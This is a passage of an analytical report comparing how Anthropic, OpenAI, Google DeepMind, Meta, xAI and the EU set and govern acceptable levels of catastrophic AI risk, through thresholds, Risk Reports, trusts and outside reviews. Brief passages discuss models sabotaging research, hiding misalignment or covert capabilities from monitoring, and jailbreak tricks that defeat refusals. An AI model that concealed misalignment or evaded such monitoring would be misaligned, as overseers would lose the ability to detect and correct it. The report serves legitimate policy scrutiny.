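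The lists differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe much more easily than before. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and report its findings. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced alone. It has therefore published its view of what adequate safety would require, while reserving the right to continue without meeting that standard.

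Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

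Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had passed them. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. US politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had described its highest grade of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

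Anthropic deserves some credit for that last choice, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to notice. The collective action argument depends on predicting that rivals would continue if Anthropic paused, and that their models would be more dangerous than the ones Anthropic would otherwise have built. Both predictions may be right, but every developer can make the same predictions about the others, and the company making them benefits from continuing.

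### Who approves what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, bases its approval process on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft the report. Other employees criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body described below.

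If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

| Decision | Who proposes or drafts | Who approves | Part played by the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment adequate, and may development or deployment go ahead? | Anthropic's specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the report after approval |
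| The same, when marginal risk plays a major role | Anthropic's specialists | Board and Trust | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy, including its thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Gives advice |
| Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Trust | Must approve |

The policy does not name anyone to decide when marginal risk plays a major role. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, that decision presumably falls to one of the two people whose power the rule is meant to limit. If they described a risk as low in absolute terms and mentioned competitors only in passing, the board and Trust would not get a vote. Anthropic has some protection against this. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year,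 an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The board's power to change the policy includes the power to remove the rule that gives the Trust a veto. The directors must consult the Trust first, but they don't need its consent.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it had five members with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose these first members for their experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and they were to choose their own successors. The Trust's main power is to appoint and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic planned for that share to grow into a majority of the board.

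For the safety policy's first two and a half years, the Trust's powers under it were mostly rights to be informed and consulted. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the Trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and required the company to brief the Trust regularly. These changes strengthen the Trust, because a body that depends on management for its information can't do much with a veto.

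Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public in November 2026 showed the limits of the Trust's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the prospectus that the company filed with the US securities regulator in October. The founders hold a special class of share. On Mowshowitz's reading, it will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them remain. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but control passes to the Trust once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also judged that the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

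The trustees come closest of anyone involved in Anthropic's decisions to approving an acceptable level of risk, because they gain nothing from a release. But their authority to accept a risk on Anthropic's behalf comes from the company's own legal documents. Nobody has authorised them to accept it for the people who would be harmed, and neither the trustees nor the company has to ask those people.

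### Thresholds rewritten as models approached them

Anthropic records every change to the policy in a public log, so it is unusually easy to see how the thresholds moved. The board approved the evaluations in advance until October 2024, when version 2.0 ended the practice. The company would now make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of passing or failing tests fixed beforehand. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This describes the science fairly, but advance approval had kept the people who ran the tests from choosing what would count as a pass after seeing the results, and the new arrangement has no equivalent safeguard.

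In the same version, Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it had previously required stronger safeguards, but would now require only more testing and preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the capabilities did not justify the safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the latest round had been three days late, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. It considered both lapses harmless and concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility.

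In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that attackers would be more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of the theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic made the change about a week before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet the standard.

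Anthropic has revised its thresholds for automated research more than its other thresholds. From March 2025 it had two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold. A separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage took over much of its purpose. The remaining threshold for automated research was much higher, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

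By version 3.4, the test uses a different baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, which takes much more than twice the research output. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company that doubles its pace has to achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that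 year instead of three times.

If progress speeds up for reasons other than AI, the faster pace can become part of the baseline, and meeting the threshold then requires doubling a faster rate. Anthropic also specified in July 2026 that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but it leaves out the danger that once AI does most of the research, people may lose track of what it is doing, whatever the pace of progress.

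In May 2026 Anthropic made one part of its threshold for novel biological weapons stricter. The February version concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the May version concerns damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so it covers more weapons. The May version also replaced "significantly help" with the specialist standard, which Anthropic later judged Mythos 5.1 had not met. Whether the new threshold is stricter overall depends on the model, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of risk under either wording.

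### Marginal risk and its critics

Anthropic excludes rivals' new models from the baseline for its biological tests. It considers how much risk its own models add later, when it decides what to do. It may conclude that industry-wide AI risk is high but that it should continue anyway, because other developers' systems would impose much of that risk regardless.

In a report that makes this argument, Anthropic has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also has to set out the benefits of continuing, which may include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so it can count its own place at the frontier as a benefit to the world.

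Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations that depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation between these two, which is the one in the collective action argument, where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. However, it has stated since April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

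Marginal reasoning can lead to a total level of risk that nobody chose, as in the invented example. Approval by Anthropic's board and Trust makes careless use of the argument less likely, but it cannot solve this problem because they vote only on the risk Anthropic adds. Even if every developer had a similar trust, each could honestly approve a small addition without considering the total. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

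Critics have focused on version 3's withdrawal of the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not show that the risk was under control. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed this change among the actions that led him to question what Anthropic stands for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and aggressively blocking dangerous biology requests. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions.

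In *responsible scaling policy v3*, published on the day of the change, Karnofsky (2026) defended it as an insider, speaking for himself and not for the company. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The earlier texts support him, which weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise. It also means that the old limit would last only as long as the board was willing to keep it. Such a promise still has some force, because withdrawing it draws the kind of criticism that Anthropic received. Under version 3, the company can exceed its own recommendations without withdrawing a promise.

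### Risk Reports and outside review

Each Risk Report must explain whether and why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the remaining risks. This requirement comes closer to stating a risk tolerance than a capability threshold does, because the company must defend its decision as well as the test result. But the policy does not specify how large the benefits must be to justify a given number of expected deaths.

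The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment and rests on eight claims. Among them are that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

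Readers can attach very different numbers to these words. Someone who takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 60% would put the chance of hidden misalignment that the company fails to contain at 1 in 250. Someone who takes them as 5% and 55% would put it at about 1 in 44. Both figures overstate the danger, since a misaligned model may be unable to cause a catastrophe or may never try. But two people who agree with every claim in the argument could still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, and neither could compare their estimate with a yearly limit such as HSE's.

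METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

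METR's agreement gives little reassurance about future models, since a risk that is low because models are limited will rise as they improve. METR assessed how large the risk was and did not claim to decide on anyone's behalf whether to accept it.

In November METR published a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, the last date its review covered, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold for automated research by then. In the public report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic found it "plausible" that the true figure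 was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example of a 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

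METR had unusually good access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial interest,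 and outsiders who can't see the material can't tell how much each counted.

### The threshold Anthropic declared met

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

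A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 lets the company declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before it observes one. This rule is sensible because measurements of progress lag behind the research, and a company that waited for them could act too late. The drawback is that outsiders have even less to check. Anthropic would not let METR describe its forecasts for future models, among other material, and did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

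The declaration triggers Anthropic's own plan for security research, logging and alignment tests, but it does not oblige the company to stop, and the stronger measures remain recommendations. A Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model must also go to an external reviewer if Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its pace and models still to come. It is therefore unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and the Responsible Scaling Officer again decides how to interpret the policy.

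Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website by 12 November, although the company had promised further reports. Investors therefore learned of the declaration from a document written for them, before the company had explained it to anyone else. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, on the eve of the share sale, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute condemned the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself, in a statement whose signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as its competitive advantage. Mowshowitz's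 reading of the prospectus supports the second part of this accusation. By his account, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve self-improvement.

### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was also pausing the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

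Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as early moves towards rules he would like to see in law. He also stated the risk tolerance behind them more openly than the policy does. He wrote that risks can never be zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small". Anthropic would stop, he wrote, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He rejected a general halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

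The delay is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would never slow down alone. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow its work only if the whole industry did. It is less clear how much the delay improves safety. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The weeks of delay may still be useful if the company finishes security work that it would otherwise have done after training began.

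Amodei set a minimum delay of six weeks but did not set a level of risk that the next model must meet. Anthropic decides whether to start training in January, and it can do so even if the security and alignment work has gone badly. No outside body can enforce Anthropic's policy, whereas a nuclear operator that voluntarily shuts down a reactor may restart it only under licence conditions that an inspector can enforce.

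## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also write their own safety frameworks and judge for themselves whether they have followed them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the four. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The other three companies replaced their frameworks in 2026: Meta on 7 April, Google DeepMind on 17 April and xAI on 30 June.

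All four companies commit to releasing a dangerous model only after reducing its risk to an acceptable level or, in OpenAI's wording, "sufficiently" minimising it. None of them publishes what probability of disaster it would accept.

### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI has two capability levels. A model is High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal document, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single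 incident. OpenAI has not published a figure for the acceptable probability of either level of harm.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this the day after it reached the conclusion. But it also writes the standard for ending a halt, so how long a halt lasts depends on when the company is satisfied with its own work.

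Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked" levels for less severe but significant harm. The company considers a model acceptable if it is below all these levels. If a model reaches one, the company judges whether the safeguards are proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". For models that greatly help cyberattackers, for example, it recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile, because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt. Google sets no upper limit on risk. HSE also let nuclear operators weigh cost against safety, but only when the risk was below such a limit.

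Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as small groups with little skill obtaining biological weapons, then identifies the abilities that would make them possible. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such an outcome. A model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would uniquely enable the outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release.

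The 2026 revision made Meta's thresholds easier to reach and their consequences milder. The first version, from February 2025, generally applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and few models would ever be the only way to cause one. The revision changed the instruction for a critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta must still reduce the risk to its moderate level before release. The new wording may describe what the company would have done anyway, since a developer that found good safeguards would be unlikely to withhold a model forever. Even so, the revised thresholds never require Meta to abandon a model.

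### Numbers that measure refusals

Meta publishes a few numerical limits as illustrations. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support the development of biological weapons, a model has to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum is 40% when testers use typical tricks to bypass its safeguards. Meta may demand more of a very capable model, and it wants evidence that the safeguards withstand the strongest known attacks.

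xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once had stricter limits of this kind. In the version of December 2025, xAI (2025) required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Meta's example for MASK is a score of at least 40%, which would permit slightly more lying if the score counts honest answers.

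A refusal rate measures safeguards, but it is a poor guide to the remaining risk. If a trick works 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one unsafe answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. The limits are also the same whether the refused information would help kill ten people or a million.

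The version in force since 30 June 2026 has neither of xAI's earlier limits. xAI (2026) now says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, applies acceptance criteria with a "margin of security", and reviews its "risk tiers" before accepting the remaining risk. It describes a more complete process than before but doesn't publish the criteria or the tiers. The old limits were lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would have passed, but an outsider could have run the same test and checked whether xAI met its target.

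### Who accepts the remaining risk

OpenAI describes its chain of approval in the most detail. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

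| Company | Who accepts the risk of a release | Board's role | Who approves changes to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A committee oversees decisions, and the board may reverse them | Chief executive or delegate, on the group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function", not named | Not described | Unnamed corporate bodies review them |
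| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | The same two officers |
| xAI | Not named | Not described | Not described |

At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who also oversees the development of safeguards and tests. One passage of Meta's framework allows either of them to approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Either way, the decision is made within the part of the company that builds the models, although a separate internal team periodically reviews how Meta manages risk.

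In April 2026, Google added a one-paragraph section on governance that describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but doesn't identify anyone in it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new tracked levels and stronger security but called this section thin. A company of Google's size surely has people who make these decisions, perhaps carefully, but the public can't tell how senior they are or whether they are also responsible for the product's revenue.

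None of the four companies has an equivalent of Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and must approve certain releases. OpenAI's board has broader power, since it can reverse any release decision for any reason, but if it doesn't intervene, the chief executive's acceptance of the risk stands.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition slows such a race but doesn't prevent it, because a company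 that only has to do better than a careless rival can still do much worse than it originally promised.

OpenAI also considers its rivals when making ordinary decisions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what protection other companies apply. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so the group could find modest safeguards sufficient because similar models are already available, without OpenAI declaring that it had lowered its standard. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, although it may redact or summarise it.

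Google defines acceptable misuse risk partly by comparison with other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches other developers' protection for similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks. It doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on a competitor's conduct, or to remain more careful than that competitor.

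Google reasonably argues, for part of this, that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Securing one model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is slightly less capable, costs more to use or might soon get better safeguards. Google itself decides how similar the models must be for the argument to apply, and if its rivals reason the same way, the least careful company sets the acceptable level of risk for all of them.

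Meta and xAI have no clause of this kind, though Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework allowed answers to otherwise restricted requests when the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. The exception applied to individual pieces of information, and xAI removed it in June.

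### One biological threat, several baselines

OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives people with basic scientific training "meaningful" help in making a known biological agent, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. This criterion does not depend on how many people the agent would kill, although the category exists because of harms that reach thousands.

Google's definitions of its levels refer directly to the scale of harm. A model reaches the critical level if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If the attacks would be significant but not severe, the model reaches only the tracked level. Google must still assess the remaining risk at that level, but it does not have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

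Meta's nearest category is the spread of "known medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill. A model is high-risk if it would be a material factor in that spread. Meta uses inconsistent baselines. Its framework includes an outcome only if attackers could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, but its definition of an uplift study lets the control group use "existing AI models". xAI's old limit depended on how often the model answered restricted questions and had no baseline. xAI's current text states no limit for this case.

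The risk a new model appears to add can depend on the baseline. If novices complete 10% of a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with AI models already on the market, and 30% with the new model, then the new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over existing models. A company could truthfully report either figure, so comparing it with another company's figure would tell readers little about which model was more dangerous.

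Google's framework uses both approaches. It defines its capability level against a fixed baseline without generative AI, so a rival's release can't keep a model below that level. But Google does consider the rival's model when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The fixed baseline therefore guarantees an assessment but doesn't necessarily affect what Google decides afterwards.

These choices matter most when a company makes them late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them. The paper warns that frontier AI safety practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. A baseline that changes whenever a competitor releases a model is hard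 to fix in advance, but a developer could at least decide beforehand which rival models would count towards it, and how much.

The companies also disagree about when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Anthropic's threshold, which it declared met in November 2026, is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Meta looks for a pattern of its model reaching top scores on new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication. A developer that had doubled its pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and remain far from OpenAI's. But OpenAI would have to halt development at its threshold, while Anthropic would only have to carry out its security and alignment plans. Neither company has published a risk estimate that would show which combination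 of threshold and response is safer.

### What an outside assessment found

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria that covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, largely because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

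One criterion was whether a company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about how much risk to accept, and Google DeepMind scored 10% on it. xAI has since listed surveys, interviews with lay people and "community consultations" among the methods it may use to gather information, for example on how models affect vulnerable groups. A company could use all of these methods without asking anyone what chance of a catastrophe they would accept.

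SaferAI scored companies on what they had promised in writing, which may be more or less than they do, and deciding how far a vague sentence meets a criterion takes judgement. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, had also helped write the risk management method that its criteria came from, so a low score partly means a company does not follow SaferAI's own recommendations. SaferAI acknowledges in the study that young industries naturally score lower than nuclear power or aviation would.

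The companies' low scores are harder to excuse when compared with what their peers already do. A developer that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where a developer that did this would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Naming a responsible executive or giving internal auditors a role requires no advance in the science of AI risk, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

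Google, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks since the assessment. Meta now names the officers who decide and publishes a log of its changes. Google has added tracked levels but still does not name a decision-maker. xAI now describes its process more fully but has removed its numbers.

### The companies' case

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. For example, Google can use records of its own progress to judge whether AI is speeding up research dangerously, while a regulator would have to ask for those records. Developers can also revise their tests quickly. OpenAI explained in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Google says it can't always know which safeguards will suit a model more advanced than today's.

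The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the task as preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. SaferAI quotes this description in its assessment and agrees that this sets frontier AI apart from older industries, which learned gradually from accidents. A detailed rule that a legislature wrote in 2024 might now require the wrong tests.

The companies also consult specialists. xAI worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the US standards agency NIST and others to identify the steps in making a biological weapon that its models should refuse to help with. OpenAI takes advice from academics, independent experts and the US government, and acknowledges that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks without classified information. Meta writes that it will have to work with government officials on some catastrophic risks,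 because only those officials have the necessary knowledge.

This is a strong case for letting developers run the tests and propose the thresholds, but it has much less bearing on who should choose the risk tolerance, which is not a technical question.

The acceptable level of risk also does not have to change as fast as the tests. Meta bases its framework on outcomes because it considers the catastrophes it wants to prevent "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any particular model. By the same reasoning, a public body could set the acceptable likelihood of those catastrophes while developers updated the tests every month. OpenAI, Google and Meta promise only that they will review their frameworks at least once a year, and HSE published its limits for nuclear power within about two years of the recommendation to do so.

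The companies might argue that a limit on risk makes no sense without considering the benefits, and that they understand those benefits best. Meta does weigh the benefits, but it acknowledges that even when it can put a dollar value on one, there is often "an element of subjective judgement" about how important that benefit is to society. Two Meta executives make that judgement under its framework.

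## The European Union's Code of Practice and technical standards

European law requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the serious risks those models create, but it does not specify how much risk may remain. Each company proposes that level in its own framework. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

### From the legislature to the developer

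The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with different rules for "unacceptable", high and limited risks. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The Council gave final approval on 21 May, the day developers made their commitments in Seoul.

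Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires the providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Systemic risks are those specific to the most capable models that could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article does not specify how much providers must reduce these risks. A developer that cut expected deaths from 100 a year to 99 would literally have mitigated the risk, though a regulator would be very unlikely to accept that.

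Until an official European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of Article 55 reproduced by DATUREX. The Commission published one such code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter turns the duty to mitigate systemic risks into a commitment to keep them "acceptable".

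| Stage | Who decides | What they decide about acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Parliament and Council | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Independent experts write it, and the Commission and national representatives judge it adequate | Providers that sign must set criteria for acceptable risk and meet them |
| Safety framework | Each provider | The criteria |
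| Release of a model | Each provider | Whether the model meets the criteria |
| Enforcement, from August 2026 | The Commission, through the AI Office | Whether the provider has met its duties, and what it must change if not |

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

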